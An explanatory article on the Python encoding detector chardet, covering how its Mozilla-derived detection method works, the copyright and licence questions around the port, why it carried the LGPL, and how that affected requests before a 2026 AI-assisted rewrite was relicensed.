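# Chardet's LGPL licence, its origin in Mozilla's detector, and the problem it posed for requests

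## What are chardet and requests, and how does a software licence bind their users?

Chardet is a Python library that guesses the character encoding of text. Mark Pilgrim, a web developer and author of Python books, released it in 2006 as a port (a translation into another programming language that keeps the design) of a detector from the Mozilla browser. Requests is a far better-known Python library that programs use to fetch web pages and other data over HTTP, the protocol of the web. For years, anyone who installed requests also got chardet, which came under the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL). Some users could not accept that licence. The requests maintainers stopped requiring chardet on Python 3 in 2021. In March 2026 chardet's own maintainer, Dan Blanchard, released a version that he had rewritten with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and put it under a licence with fewer conditions.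 Pilgrim objected that Blanchard had no right to change the licence.

### Guessing an encoding

A computer stores text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, and a character encoding is the scheme that pairs bytes with characters. Most websites now use UTF-8, which covers nearly every script. Older files and servers often use an encoding for one language or region, such as Shift_JIS for Japanese or windows-1251 for Russian. Chardet's *Frequently asked questions* compares the encoding to a decryption key, because a reader needs it to turn the bytes back into text.

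Blanchard, in *chardet rewrite controversy*, reprints an example built on the two bytes C4 and E3, written in hexadecimal. In GB2312, a Chinese encoding, the pair makes one character, 你 ("you"). In Shift_JIS, C4 is a complete character of the Japanese katakana script, and E3 is the first half of another character whose second half is missing. In UTF-8 the pair is an error, because the byte after C4 must fall in a range that excludes E3. In windows-1251 the bytes read as Дг, and in ISO-8859-1, an encoding for Western European languages, they read as Äã. Both readings are valid but make no sense. The bytes alone don't show which reading the writer meant.

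Strictly speaking, the task is impossible, as stated in the FAQ. But a program can make a good guess because languages are not random. People rarely write Ä next to ã, while 你 is one of the most common characters in Chinese, so a program with statistics on typical text can rank the candidate encodings. The ranking is weak for two bytes but usually good for a few paragraphs.

Guessing an encoding is still meant as a last resort. An HTTP reply can name its encoding in a header, a line of information that the server sends before the content, and HTML and XML documents can also declare theirs. The FAQ advises following these labels wherever they exist. Mozilla's developers also separated reading labels from guessing. One module of the browser read the label in a web page, and they used the name "charset detector" only for the module that guessed.

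Encoding labels are sometimes missing or wrong. The *Frequently asked questions* for charset_normalizer, a newer detector that competes with chardet, reports that a 2021 check of about 33,000 popular websites found some 3,400 responses with no declared encoding, and roughly half of those were not in UTF-8. A library that fetches pages from arbitrary servers will encounter such cases every day.

Requests' *Advanced Usage* describes how requests chooses an encoding. When a program asks for a reply as text, requests first looks for an encoding in the HTTP header. If it finds none, it calls a detector, with one large exception. If the header describes the content as some kind of text, which includes ordinary HTML pages, but names no encoding, requests skips the detector and assumes ISO-8859-1, as an older version of the HTTP standard specified. This assumption is often wrong. One user complained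 on GitHub, a code-hosting site, that requests had decoded a UTF-8 page as ISO-8859-1, making the text unusable. This kind of error turns é into Ã©. The programmer can correct it by setting the encoding by hand.

Requests therefore uses chardet less than one might expect. It calls the detector when, for example, a reply has no description of its content or an XML file has a non-text label. A program could fetch thousands of well-labelled pages without ever using chardet, though chardet would still be installed.

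### How chardet gets into other people's programs

Programmers rarely write all of a program's code themselves. A library that a program needs to run is called a dependency. Python programmers usually install dependencies with pip, a tool that downloads them from a public collection called the Python Package Index.

Suppose a developer writes an application that compares prices in online shops and uses requests to fetch the pages. Requests is then a dependency of the application. Before the change of 2021, requests itself depended on chardet, so pip downloaded chardet as well. Chardet was a transitive dependency of the application, needed only because requests needed it, and the developer may never have heard of it. The chain of dependencies can be longer, since the application may itself be a library that others build on.

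Chardet became widely used because requests depended on it. Edge (2015) reported in *Adding Requests to the standard library* that requests was the most popular package on the index, with about 42 million downloads, and that its two major dependencies were chardet and urllib3, which manages network connections. Pip also used requests. Blanchard now puts chardet's own downloads at more than 130 million a month.

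A project can also include a library by vendoring it, which means copying the library's source code into its own package and shipping the two together. Requests once vendored chardet. When Python's developers discussed adding requests to the standard library, the set of modules that comes with every copy of Python, a participant in Python's *requests in the stdlib* (2013) wrote that requests would first have to stop vendoring chardet and urllib3. Mozilla also vendors chardet, the Python port of its own detector. Firefox's source code contains a copy of version 5.2.0 under the LGPL.

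The two arrangements differ only slightly in technical terms, but they determine who distributes chardet. With an ordinary dependency, the application's author can publish the application alone, and each user's computer downloads chardet from the package index. With vendoring, the author distributes chardet along with the application, which matters because most licence conditions take effect on distribution.

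### Copyright, permission and derivative works

In nearly every country, whoever writes a piece of code (or their employer, if they wrote it as part of the job) owns the copyright as soon as it is written, without having to register it or add a notice. Others need the owner's permission to copy, change or distribute the code, apart from exceptions such as fair use in American law. The owner can give this permission through a licence, usually with conditions, but does not give it just by putting the code on a public website. A licence can bind people who never signed anything, because a company that ships chardet without meeting the conditions has no permission to ship it and so infringes the copyright.

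The notice that Debian, a Linux distribution, keeps for chardet grants users permission to "redistribute it and/or modify it" on the condition that they do so under the terms of the LGPL, version 2.1 or later. It lists the copyright holders as Netscape Communications Corporation, the Mozilla Foundation, Pilgrim, and later contributors.

Netscape is on the list, although it wrote no Python for chardet, because chardet began as a derivative work, meaning a work based on an earlier one. The translator of a novel, for example, owns the copyright in their choice of words but cannot publish the translation without permission from the original's copyright holder. A port is also a derivative work. Pilgrim had the permission he needed for his because Mozilla offered its code to everyone under a choice of three licences, including the LGPL. Each later contribution added another copyright. To release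 such a program under new terms, a maintainer needs the right to do so from every copyright holder whose code is still in it.

Copyright protects code as written, but not the underlying method. *A composite approach to language/encoding detection*, by two Netscape engineers, Li and Momoi, describes how Mozilla's detector works, and anyone may read the paper and write a similar detector from scratch. According to Blanchard, IBM's detector was inspired by the paper but is an independent implementation.

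In *The relicensing of chardet*, Corbet (2026) imagines a language model translating chardet from Python into Lisp. The two languages look so different that a line-by-line comparison would find little in common, but most people would still call the result derived. Many cases between a disguised translation like this and a fresh program based on a known method are unclear, and the dispute over the 2026 rewrite is about where the new chardet falls between the two.

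### Permissive and copyleft licences

Open-source licences all allow people to use, change and pass on the code, but under different conditions. Permissive licences set very few. The MIT licence, one of the most common, requires anyone who passes the code on to include the copyright notice and the licence text. A company that does this may build the code into a closed product and sell it. The BSD and Apache 2.0 licences are also permissive.

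A copyleft licence also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to do so under the same licence, so that the next recipient gets the same freedoms. The GNU General Public License (GPL) is the best-known copyleft licence, and its requirement extends the furthest. Anyone who distributes a program containing GPL code must license the whole program under the GPL and make its source code available. Someone who only runs the program, or changes it for private use, has neither obligation.

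The LGPL is stricter than the MIT licence but less strict than the GPL. Anyone who distributes a modified version of an LGPL library must keep the library under the LGPL, but a program that only uses the library can remain closed source if its distributor meets certain conditions concerning the library. Kladaric, in *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room*, writes that under this arrangement any project can use the code and nobody can take the improvements private, which is accurate if "private" means distributing them as closed source.

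Which kind of licence a project picks depends on whether its developers worry more that people won't use the code or that people will use it and give nothing back. The choice can change. Asahi Linux, which brought Linux to Macs with Apple's own processors, for years put most of its code under MIT so that other operating systems could reuse it. According to Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026), it switched to the GPL in November 2026 after finding that people were using language models to launder licences.

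The LGPL's middle position caused problems for chardet in two places. One was Python's standard library, which takes only permissively licensed code because Python is distributed inside many kinds of commercial products. Meeker, in *The Chardet Controversy*, quotes the Python Software Foundation's rule that contributions must be under one of two licences, the Academic Free License 2.1 or Apache 2.0. The other was in projects that pack a Python program and all its libraries into a single executable file. Berlin-Taylor raised this concern in *Switch LGPL'd chardet for MIT licensed charset_normalizer*, the change that ended the requirement for chardet in requests. Such a project distributes chardet even if its developers haven't noticed, and Berlin-Taylor thought it unclear whether the whole file then had to be licensed under the LGPL.

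### Dates

- September 2001: Li and Momoi's paper on the Mozilla detector was on the programme of a Unicode conference in San Jose for the 12th. The announcement, which survives in Tenney (2001), in *auto-detecting the character encoding of an uploaded file*, already linked to the detector's public source code.

- 23 December 2006: Pilgrim released chardet 1.0.

- October 2011: Pilgrim withdrew from the internet. His websites began to answer with the HTTP code "410 Gone", and his GitHub and Twitter accounts disappeared, according to *Searching For Mark Pilgrim* (2011), a blog post whose writer soon added that he was fine. Reagle (2012), in *410 gone*, uses the word "infocide" for this kind of exit. Other programmers picked up chardet, and Blanchard became its main maintainer within about two years.

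- 2015: Kenneth Reitz, who led requests, discussed a move into the standard library with Python's core developers in April. Most of them agreed that requests was better off outside, where it could issue security fixes quickly; Edge's report of the meeting does not mention the LGPL. Blanchard recalls a separate exchange that year in which Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, asked him about adding chardet, and says the licence put an end to it.

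- July 2021: Requests 2.26.0 replaced chardet with the MIT-licensed charset_normalizer as the default on Python 3. Python 2 users still needed chardet, and requests went on using it wherever it was already installed.

- 2 March 2026: Blanchard released chardet 7.0.0, the rewrite. The date is the one in chardet's *Changelog* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, puts it a day later, and some accounts give 4 March, the day on which Pilgrim posted his objection. The new version came out under MIT. On 24 March Blanchard changed that to 0BSD, which does not even require a notice, and applied the change to the earlier 7.x releases as well, so the current changelog describes 7.0.0 as 0BSD from the start.

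## What did chardet take from Mozilla's encoding detector?

Chardet took almost everything from Mozilla's detector: its method, its division into parts, and the tables of numbers those parts use. Li and Momoi designed the method for Netscape's browser. When a page appeared as garbled characters, users had to try encodings from a menu until one looked right, and the two engineers wanted a detector good enough to make the menu unnecessary. They combined three techniques because each fails on encodings that another handles well.

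### Ruling out encodings byte by byte

Many encodings for East Asian languages, as well as UTF-8, can use two or more bytes for a character. None of these encodings allows every combination of bytes, so a detector can rule one out as soon as it finds an invalid combination. Frank Tang, another Netscape engineer, had found an efficient way to do this. His program runs one state machine per encoding and feeds each byte to all of them. Each machine stores only its current state and uses a table to find the next state when it receives a new byte.

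Three of the states have names. A machine begins in START and returns there after each complete legal character. An illegal sequence sends it to ERROR, and the detector then rules out that encoding. A sequence that no other encoding could contain sends it to ITS ME, and the detector immediately chooses that encoding. The machine for GB18030, a large Chinese encoding that includes GB2312, can reach ITS ME after a single four-byte character consisting of a high byte (one above 127), a digit, another high byte and another digit. The other states have only numbers, and most of them mean that the machine is partway through a character.

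Each machine needs two tables. One sorts the 256 byte values into a few classes, so that bytes with the same role share an entry. The other holds the next state for every combination of state and class, in one long row of entries numbered from 0. Chardet has itself been a model for a Ruby version, and gem.sh's *class CharDet::CodingStateMachine* shows the lookup rule there:

next state = state table [current state × number of classes + class of the new byte]

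The bytes C4 E3, which make 你 in GB2312, go through two of Mozilla's machines as follows. START counts as state 0.

- **UTF-8 (16 classes).** C4 belongs to class 6, so the machine looks up entry 0 × 16 + 6 = 6 and finds 12. In state 12 it needs one more byte, between 80 and BF. E3 belongs to class 8, and entry 12 × 16 + 8 = 200 holds ERROR. The text can't be UTF-8.
- **GB18030 (7 classes).** C4 belongs to class 6, and entry 6 holds 3. E3 also belongs to class 6, and entry 3 × 7 + 6 = 27 holds START. The machine has read one legal character of two bytes.

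That doesn't prove the text is Chinese. The same pair is a legal character in Mozilla's tables for Big5 (traditional Chinese), EUC-TW (also Chinese), EUC-JP (Japanese) and EUC-KR (Korean). Shift_JIS also remains possible, because its machine is only halfway through a character. The two bytes eliminate only UTF-8 from the seven multi-byte encodings that chardet originally tested this way. The technique is nearly useless for single-byte encodings, since almost every byte is legal in almost all of them.

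### Counting common characters

Written Chinese has thousands of characters but repeats a few hundred of them constantly. To choose among the encodings that survive, Li and Momoi counted how often a text uses the 512 commonest characters of the language:

distribution ratio = occurrences of the 512 commonest characters ÷ occurrences of all other characters

In typical simplified Chinese, those 512 characters make up 79.135% of the text, so the ideal ratio is 0.79135 / (1 − 0.79135) = 3.79. GB2312 puts its 3,755 more common characters in a first level. Random characters from that level would give a ratio of 512 / (3755 − 512), or about 0.158, which the paper prints as 0.157. The ratio for real Chinese is about 24 times as high. The gap is wider if the random characters also come from the second level, which holds 3,008 rarer ones.

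The comparison with random text is apt because GB2312 sorts its first level by pronunciation, which scatters the common characters across the whole range. When a program reads Korean bytes as Chinese, the common Korean syllables land on Chinese characters more or less at random, and most of those are rare. The figures for the other languages follow the same formula:

| Text | Share covered by the 512 commonest | Ideal ratio | Random ratio |
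|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese | 79.1% | 3.79 | 0.157 |
| Traditional Chinese | 74.9% | 2.98 | 0.105 |
| Japanese | 92.6% | 12.58 | 0.191 |
| Korean | 98.7% | 73.24 | 0.279 |

The paper defines confidence as the measured ratio divided by the ideal ratio. A typical Chinese text scores about 1, and random characters score 0.158 / 3.79, or about 0.04.

The working program gives higher confidence than the paper's formula. In *gb2312freq.py*, Pilgrim repeats the figures 3.79 and 0.157 in a comment but sets the divisor to 0.9, about a quarter of the ideal ratio. Another file caps the result at 0.99. If 40 characters in a passage of 100 are among the 512 common characters, the ratio is 40 / 60 = 0.67. The paper's formula then gives a confidence of 0.18, and the program gives 0.74. The program reaches its 0.99 cap once 48 of the 100 are common. Random characters get about 0.175, just below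 the 0.20 that chardet requires before it reports any encoding.

Two bytes are still too few. The table in that file ranks 的, the most common Chinese character, at 0 and 你 at 547. Because 你 is just outside the top 512, a text containing only that character gets a confidence of 0 as GB2312. The low rank probably reflects the texts used to build the table, since people say "you" far more often than they write it in articles.

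### Pairs of letters

Russian has only 33 letters, and the detector had to tell apart six single-byte encodings that arrange them differently, so Li and Momoi looked at which letters follow one another. They downloaded about 20 MB of Russian text, which contained some 21.2 million pairs of neighbouring characters. Removing noise such as two spaces in a row left 20.1 million pairs.

They kept the 64 most frequent characters, which allow 64 × 64 = 4,096 different pairs. Of these, 1,961 occurred fewer than three times in the whole collection. The paper calls them negative sequences. A text read in the wrong encoding turns into a jumble of letters and soon produces many of them. The formula is:

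confidence = (share of pairs that are not negative) × (share of characters that are among the 64)

If 2% of the pairs are negative and 95% of the characters are among the 64, the confidence is 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.93. The second factor lowers the confidence when most characters fall outside the 64. In that case the program has few pairs to examine and may find no negative ones, so the first factor alone would be misleadingly high.

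By November 2002 the engineers had reversed this part. They reported in a note added to the paper that the detector now used positive sequences, which are pairs that appear often in typical text.

### Putting the techniques together

A control module handles the easy cases first. If a file begins with a byte order mark, a short signature that identifies a Unicode encoding, the module reads the encoding from that. If every byte is plain ASCII, it checks only for the escape sequences that a few older Asian encodings use. Otherwise it starts all the multi-byte and single-byte detectors and returns the encoding with the highest confidence, stopping early if one detector's confidence is high enough.

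For one unlabelled Japanese site, the detector gave EUC-JP a confidence of 0.95, GB2312 0.15, Big5 0.13 and each of the Russian encodings 0.01. Li and Momoi also tested it on the home pages of 100 popular international sites, a small sample of the kind of page it was built for, and reported 100% accuracy for the encodings it covered. In his documentation for the Python version, Pilgrim warns that in his tests it often misidentified Hungarian text in one of its two encodings as the other, and Greek text as ISO-8859-2, a Central European encoding.

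### What Pilgrim translated

The library's original documentation, *Universal Encoding Detector* (Pilgrim, 2006), dates version 1.0 to 10 January 2006. A short note of 8 March, also titled *Universal Encoding Detector* (Willison, 2006), already describes the library as ported from Mozilla. The 23 December 2006 date for version 1.0 must therefore mark a later event, perhaps an upload to the package index.

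Pilgrim wrote in the FAQ, "I have attempted to maintain as much of the original structure as possible". He called his reasons mostly selfish, because a port with the same structure is easier to update when the original changes. He also kept the original comments, which he found extensive and informative.

He later explained the design in the *Case Study* chapter of Dive Into Python 3. A class called `UniversalDetector` passes the text to "probers", objects that each test for one encoding, or for one encoding in one language. Two group probers manage them, one for multi-byte encodings and one for single-byte encodings. A multi-byte prober combines a state machine with a distribution analyser. The single-byte probers share a class, and each receives a language model, which is a table of how often letter pairs occur in a language such as Greek or Bulgarian. Hebrew needs a separate prober because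 some old pages store its lines backwards. The prober for windows-1252, a Western European encoding, is the last resort and lowers its own score so that others can rank above it.

The names in Pilgrim's module for character distribution match those in Mozilla's C++ file for the same job, and other files show the same pattern:

| Item | Mozilla (C++) | Chardet (Python) |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution analysis | `CharDistribution.cpp` | `chardistribution.py` |
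| Chinese frequency table | `GB2312Freq.tab` | `gb2312freq.py` |
| State tables | `nsMBCSSM.cpp` | `mbcssm.py` |
| Class for Chinese | `GB2312DistributionAnalysis` | `GB2312DistributionAnalysis` |
| Method for the score | `GetConfidence` | `get_confidence` |
| The divisor | `mTypicalDistributionRatio` | `_mTypicalDistributionRatio` |
| Named states | `eStart`, `eError`, `eItsMe` | `START`, `ERROR`, `ITS_ME` |

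The Mozilla state names come from a header file that KDE, a Linux desktop project, keeps a copy of, and the Python ones come from a later chardet release.

The code inside the methods is also similar. Both versions of the scoring method first check whether the text contained any relevant characters, then compute the same fraction in the same order, then apply the same cap of 0.99. Both include the comment "if we didn't receive any character in our consideration range, return negative answer", and another explaining that the cap is there because the programmers don't want to be 100% sure.

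Chardet's state tables also draw on Mozilla's. Pilgrim's *mbcssm.py* has a table named GB2312 whose byte classes match Mozilla's GB18030 table entry for entry. Mozilla had stopped using its older GB2312 table but left it in its source file as a comment. The Python file also keeps Mozilla's remark about the length of class 6 characters, with "validing" corrected to "validating".

Pilgrim worked from Mozilla's program rather than the paper, which matters for copyright. Chardet divides by a "typical" ratio that the paper never mentions, and its constant for that ratio has the same name as Mozilla's. A programmer working only from the paper would have divided by the ideal ratio.

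Pilgrim's translation also introduced a bug in the Shift_JIS class, where he wrote `order =- 1`, evidently meaning to subtract one from a character's position in the table. In Python this sets the position to −1, so the early version ignored every Japanese character whose second byte was above 7F.

### Which parts does copyright cover?

Chardet contains none of Mozilla's C++ code, because Python can't run C++. But copyright in a program covers more than its exact wording, and American law lists translations as an example of derivative works. The question is how much of Mozilla's detector was protected by copyright in the first place.

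Blanchard has an interest in the answer, since he is defending his rewrite, but the test he cites is the usual American one, from *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992). A court describes the program at several levels, from its overall purpose down to single lines. At each level it filters out what copyright doesn't protect, including ideas, standard idioms and anything the problem requires. Then it compares what is left with the other program.

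The filter removes the 2006 port's detection method from what copyright protects, so anyone may use state machines to reject encodings or divide the number of common characters by the number of rare ones. It also removes facts about the encodings, such as the UTF-8 rule that the byte C4 must be followed by a byte from 80 to BF.

Mozilla's programmers decided which classes to create, what each would track, how they would pass results to one another, and how to explain the code in comments. Some of these decisions follow from the method, since any such detector needs a component for each encoding. A court might discount those, but it is hard to see how it could discount all of the decisions. Pilgrim deliberately carried them over and said so, which is enough to make chardet a derivative work with or without the tables.

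The state tables combine rules from the encoding standards with Mozilla's own choices. An encoding's standard fixes which byte sequences are legal, but Mozilla chose how to number the states, and its UTF-8 machine would work equally well with different numbers. Mozilla also departed from the standards where real web pages did. Its tables accept the byte 00, which some pages contained, and the Shift_JIS table accepts A0, which is illegal in that encoding. The Python Big5 table still has a comment on allowing 00. These choices are small, and it is doubtful whether a court would protect them on their own.

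The frequency tables are harder to judge. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that the labour of collecting facts earns no copyright, although an original selection or arrangement of them can. A character's rank looks like a fact. A program did the counting, and the table lists the ranks in GB2312's own order, so nobody had to devise an arrangement. But somebody chose the texts, and the rank of 547 for 你 reflects that choice more than it reflects Chinese in general. In a collection of film subtitles, the character would rank near the top. Still, choosing a broad sample of ordinary text isn't very creative, so the case against protection seems stronger.

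The case for copyright is slightly stronger for the language models, because choosing their characters took a modest amount of human judgement. Li and Momoi picked the 64 characters for Russian mostly by frequency but allowed some adjustment, and they removed characters that behave like spaces. Whether copyright covers the tables would matter most to someone who wrote new detection code but kept the old tables. Version 7 of chardet uses newly trained models instead.

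The notice in chardet's main module lists Netscape as the initial developer and credits Pilgrim with the "port to Python" and Shy Shalom with "original C code". Debian's copy of *codingstatemachine.py*, from a later version of chardet, takes its explanation of state machines almost word for word from the Netscape paper.

Tools that attribute code by line don't show what a translation took from the original. When Blanchard ran `git blame`, which reports who last changed each line of a project, it assigned all 7,188 lines of version 1.0 to Pilgrim and none to Netscape, because Pilgrim had written every line of the translation.

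### Detectors that share only the ideas

Two other detectors use the method without the code. IBM's is part of ICU, a widely used library for handling multilingual text. For multi-byte text, the detector's source supports Blanchard's view that IBM wrote it independently. An ICU header file carries IBM's copyright notice and doesn't mention Netscape. In that file, each recogniser supplies a function called `nextChar()` that reads one whole character at a time, whereas Mozilla's state machines advance byte by byte through tables of classes and states. Like Mozilla's detector, ICU uses statistics on common characters, but nobody owns that idea.

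The other is chardetng, which Henri Sivonen wrote for Mozilla in Rust. He describes it as a new detector for Firefox, first deployed in version 73, for old pages that Chrome displayed correctly and Firefox did not. The name stands for the next generation of chardet, meaning Mozilla's old C++ detector, not the Python library. The project's description, Mozilla's *chardetng*, states that "There is no code reuse from the old chardet". The Mozilla Foundation holds the copyright and lets users choose between the Apache 2.0 and MIT licences.

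Chardetng is a weaker precedent than IBM's detector. Sivonen wrote it for Mozilla, which already distributed the old detector, so a dispute over copying was never likely. IBM was an outside company and more exposed to such a dispute, but it still published its detector under its own copyright notice.

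## Why was chardet under the LGPL when Mozilla offered a choice of three licences?

Chardet was under the LGPL because Pilgrim picked that licence in 2006 from the three that Mozilla offered. He seems never to have explained why. Accounts of the 2026 dispute often leave his choice out. *Relicensing with AI-assisted rewrite* (2026), a blog post about the new version, states that chardet, as a port of Mozilla's code, "was bound to the LGPL". In a 2021 comment reprinted by LWN, a news site about free software, Blanchard similarly wrote that he couldn't relicense chardet "because the code that chardet was originally based on was LGPL". Mozilla's code was available under the LGPL, but it was also available under two other licences.

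### The two headers

Mozilla's developers put a licence notice at the top of each source file. In `nsUniversalDetector.cpp`, the C++ file that runs the whole detector, Mozilla's notice opens with the line "Version: MPL 1.1/GPL 2.0/LGPL 2.1". MPL 1.1 is version 1.1 of the Mozilla Public License, which Netscape wrote for its browser code. The matching Python file is `universaldetector.py`, and the notice there, from Pilgrim and colleagues, repeats much of Mozilla's wording but offers fewer licences:

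| | Mozilla's C++ file | Chardet's Python file |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | Mozilla Universal charset detector code | The same |
| Initial developer | Netscape, copyright 2001 | The same |
| Contributors | Shy Shalom | Mark Pilgrim (port to Python), Shy Shalom (original C code) |
| Licences | MPL 1.1, GPL 2 or later, or LGPL 2.1 or later | LGPL 2.1 or later |

### How the three-way choice works

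Anyone who changes or distributes a file with Mozilla's notice can choose which of the three licences to follow, and has to meet only that licence's conditions. A company that wants the detector in a closed product can take it under the MPL, and someone writing a GPL program can take it under the GPL.

A recipient can also limit which licences later recipients may use. Under the notice, a recipient can drop the MPL by deleting its terms from the file and replacing them with the standard GPL or LGPL notice. Otherwise, the changed file stays available under all three licences, so an LGPL-only version exists only where somebody has edited the notice.

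If a programmer fixes a bug in Mozilla's file and replaces the notice with the LGPL one, other people can use the fixed file only under the LGPL. They can still get the original from Mozilla under the MPL, but without the fix. Pilgrim's contribution to chardet was the entire translation from C++ to Python, which Mozilla's notice doesn't cover. A Python programmer who wanted the detector under the MPL would therefore have had to translate the C++ again.

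Mozilla allowed people to drop some of the three licences from their versions of the code, but discouraged it. In its relicensing FAQ, Mozilla asks those who use the code under the GPL or LGPL to keep all three, so that everyone can share the improvements. This was only a request, so Pilgrim was free to ignore it.

In practice, he removed only the MPL option. Chardet's users could still choose the GPL, because section 3 of the LGPL lets anyone turn a copy of an LGPL library into a GPL one by changing the notice.

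Mozilla offered three licences so that its code could be used in both GPL and LGPL projects. The code was originally under the MPL or the similar Netscape Public License (NPL). The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GNU licences, held that nobody could combine such code with GPL code and distribute the result without breaking the GPL. Mozilla planned to offer the GPL as an alternative, but then noticed that the author of an LGPL library who used Mozilla code under the GPL would have to release the whole library under the GPL, so it added the LGPL as well.

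The Free Software Foundation was discouraging use of the LGPL because that licence lets closed programs use free libraries. Mozilla already let companies build closed products on its code, and it saw no justification for allowing those while excluding LGPL libraries.

Mozilla considered a permissive licence such as MIT or BSD, which would have been compatible with everything, but decided against it. Netscape had rejected the BSD licence years earlier because it "does not go far enough to ensure that developers will return their modifications". The three licences Mozilla offered are all copyleft, though they differ in strength.

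Translating the code into Python did not free Pilgrim from the licences' terms. The GPL expressly counts a translation into another language as a modification, and the LGPL has a similar rule. The MPL's definition covers changes to the "substance or structure" of the original, which very likely includes a port that keeps the original's classes and tables. Whichever licence he chose, Pilgrim would have needed separate permission from Netscape and any other copyright holder to release his port under MIT.

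### When the files got the notice

The detector began as closed code. *Universal Charset Autodetection*, a bug report opened by bobj, records that Netscape first used another company's detection library in its commercial browser. Mozilla couldn't publish that library, so the report stayed open to encourage someone to offer an open-source alternative. Netscape later supplied its own code. In about 2001, its developers removed the other company's code and moved the rest from Netscape's private source tree to Mozilla's public one.

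The detector's developers forgot to change the notices in several of the new files, which still labelled the code as Netscape's "CONFIDENTIAL AND PROPRIETARY SOURCE CODE". Another developer pointed this out and asked for a proper licence. A reviewer also called the code completely unreadable because it lacked comments. Both jobs went to Shanjian Li, who co-wrote the paper on the detector, and he spent half a day writing comments. Some of the comments that Pilgrim later praised and copied probably date from that half-day. Li then checked in a corrected version, but the report doesn't mention which licence he put on it.

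Mozilla adopted its three-licence policy on 19 September 2001. That day Gervase Markham, who ran the changeover, wrote in a comment on bluephone's *Mozilla Relicensing* (2001), a story on the news site Slashdot, that Mozilla had so far changed only 6,000 files, all of which Netscape could relicense on its own authority. Netscape employees had written the detector, so its files could have been among them, but the comment doesn't confirm this.

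Mozilla's *Historical Licensing Documents* dates the whole relicensing process to 2001–2004. Some files took longer, and Markham's tracking report, *Relicense Mozilla code to MPL/LGPL/GPL tri-license*, stayed open until about 2009. The detector's files most likely got the new notice between late 2001 and 2004. They must have had it by January 2006 if Pilgrim's use of the LGPL was valid, because an MPL-only file would not have let him choose the LGPL.

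Pilgrim's documentation doesn't identify the revision he ported, but it was probably Mozilla's code as it stood in 2005. His notice credits Shalom, so the version he used already included Shalom's contributions. Debian's copyright record for the Python package lists 2005 among the years of Netscape's copyright, and version 1.0 dates from January 2006.

### Why Pilgrim might have chosen the LGPL

In the documentation, Pilgrim explains why he kept Mozilla's structure and comments, but not why he kept only one of its three licences. He doesn't explain it in his 2026 objection either, where he relied on the LGPL's requirement that anyone who modifies the code release it under the same licence.

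Pilgrim wrote chardet's manual himself and could license it as he liked. According to Debian's record, he chose permissive, BSD-style terms. This suggests that he had no general attachment to copyleft and used it for the code because Mozilla's terms required it. The evidence is thin, since many authors want different terms for a manual and a program.

Even if that is right, it doesn't explain why he dropped the MPL. He may have wanted one short, familiar notice in place of Mozilla's long one. If he was keeping only one licence, the LGPL was a sensible choice, because both closed programs and GPL programs could use the library. Under the MPL alone, GPL programs could not, at least in the Free Software Foundation's view. But keeping all three licences would also have served both groups, and he would only have had to copy the notice.

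### What other ports did

The closest comparison is juniversalchardet, Kohei Taketa's Java translation of the same Mozilla module. Its README offers the same three licences as Mozilla. jchardet, a Java port of an older and less accurate Mozilla detector, also offers all three in its header, which still carries Mozilla's notice. Porting the detector to another language evidently didn't require anyone to choose the LGPL alone.

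Taketa's decision allowed Solr, a search server from the Apache Software Foundation, to ship juniversalchardet. Apache bars its projects from requiring LGPL libraries but accepts MPL code in compiled form, and its notice for juniversalchardet lists the MPL first, with the GPL and LGPL as alternatives. Solr could not have included the library under Pilgrim's terms.

Python also had a detector under all three licences, cChardet, though it wraps Mozilla's C++ code rather than translating it. BYVoid and Jehan packaged that code as a separate library, *uchardet*, and kept Mozilla's licences. People usually describe cChardet as MPL software, and *cchardet 2.1.7* is labelled that way, but the licence field in IBM's *cchardet-2.2.0a3+ppc64le1 metadata and description* contains the full MPL 1.1 followed by the GPL and the LGPL.

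PyYoshi labelled an early release of *cchardet*, version 0.3.5, with yet another licence, MIT. PyYoshi may have meant the label to cover only the wrapper, which was new code. The label could not have changed the terms of any Mozilla code underneath the wrapper.

Pilgrim's choice passed to later ports, such as the Ruby library rchardet, which Jeff Hodges translated from Pilgrim's Python. The notice in *universaldetector.rb*, by Hodges, Pilgrim and Shalom, is Pilgrim's notice with a line added for the Ruby port. One statement in the file still refers to a variable in Python's form, `self._mEscCharSetProber`, while the rest of the file uses Ruby's `@_mEscCharSetProber`. Because Hodges started from the Python version, he received the code only under the LGPL. Had he started from Mozilla's C++, he could have offered all three licences.

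KDE's developers discussed the same choice in July 2008. In *Hi, some comments about encoding detection (KEncodingDetector)*, a thread on a KDE mailing list, Wang (2008) offered to port Firefox's detector, which had done better than chardet in Wang's tests. Alex Merry replied that code for KDE's core libraries had to be compatible with the LGPL, not just the GPL. Wang then pointed to Mozilla's notice and explained that one could delete the other provisions and have a "clean LGPL license". Merry (2008) answered that in that case there were no licensing issues. Wang's reading of the notice matches what Pilgrim had done two years earlier.

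KDE's version of `nsUniversalDetector.cpp` now carries an MIT tag beside the copyright lines of Netscape and Wang. Debian's copyright list also gives MIT for most files in that folder, but lists two under Mozilla's three licences. Mozilla's terms don't allow relicensing under MIT, and neither KDE's header nor Debian's entry mentions a separate permission, so the tag may be a mistake. Anyone hoping to make an MIT-licensed Python port from KDE's copy would need to find that permission first.

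### What the MPL would have meant for users

A closed program may include a library under either the MPL or the LGPL. The two licences differ mainly in what they ask of the program around the library:

| | MPL 1.1 | LGPL 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| What stays under the licence | Each file that contains original code or changes to it | The library as a whole, including changes |
| Licence for a finished executable | The distributor's choice, if it leaves users' rights to the MPL source intact | The distributor's choice, within limits that the LGPL sets |
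| Replacing the library | No requirement | Users must be able to run the program with a modified library |
| Use in a GPL program | Not possible, according to the Free Software Foundation | Possible |

If the developer of the price-comparison application ships it as a single executable with the detector inside, the MPL requires them to tell users that the detector's source code is available and how to get it. They must also make the source of any changes to the detector's files available, document those changes and keep the original notices. If they publish the changes online, they must keep them there for at least twelve months, or for six months after a newer version of the same change comes out. The rest of the application can stay closed, under any licence the developer likes.

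The LGPL also requires that users of an application that includes the detector have a practical way to change the detector and run the application with their version, which is awkward when the application and the library are packaged in one file.

The MPL would also have addressed Berlin-Taylor's concern about single-file programs. Section 3.7 allows a developer to combine MPL code with other code and distribute them "as a single product", as long as the MPL code meets the licence's conditions.

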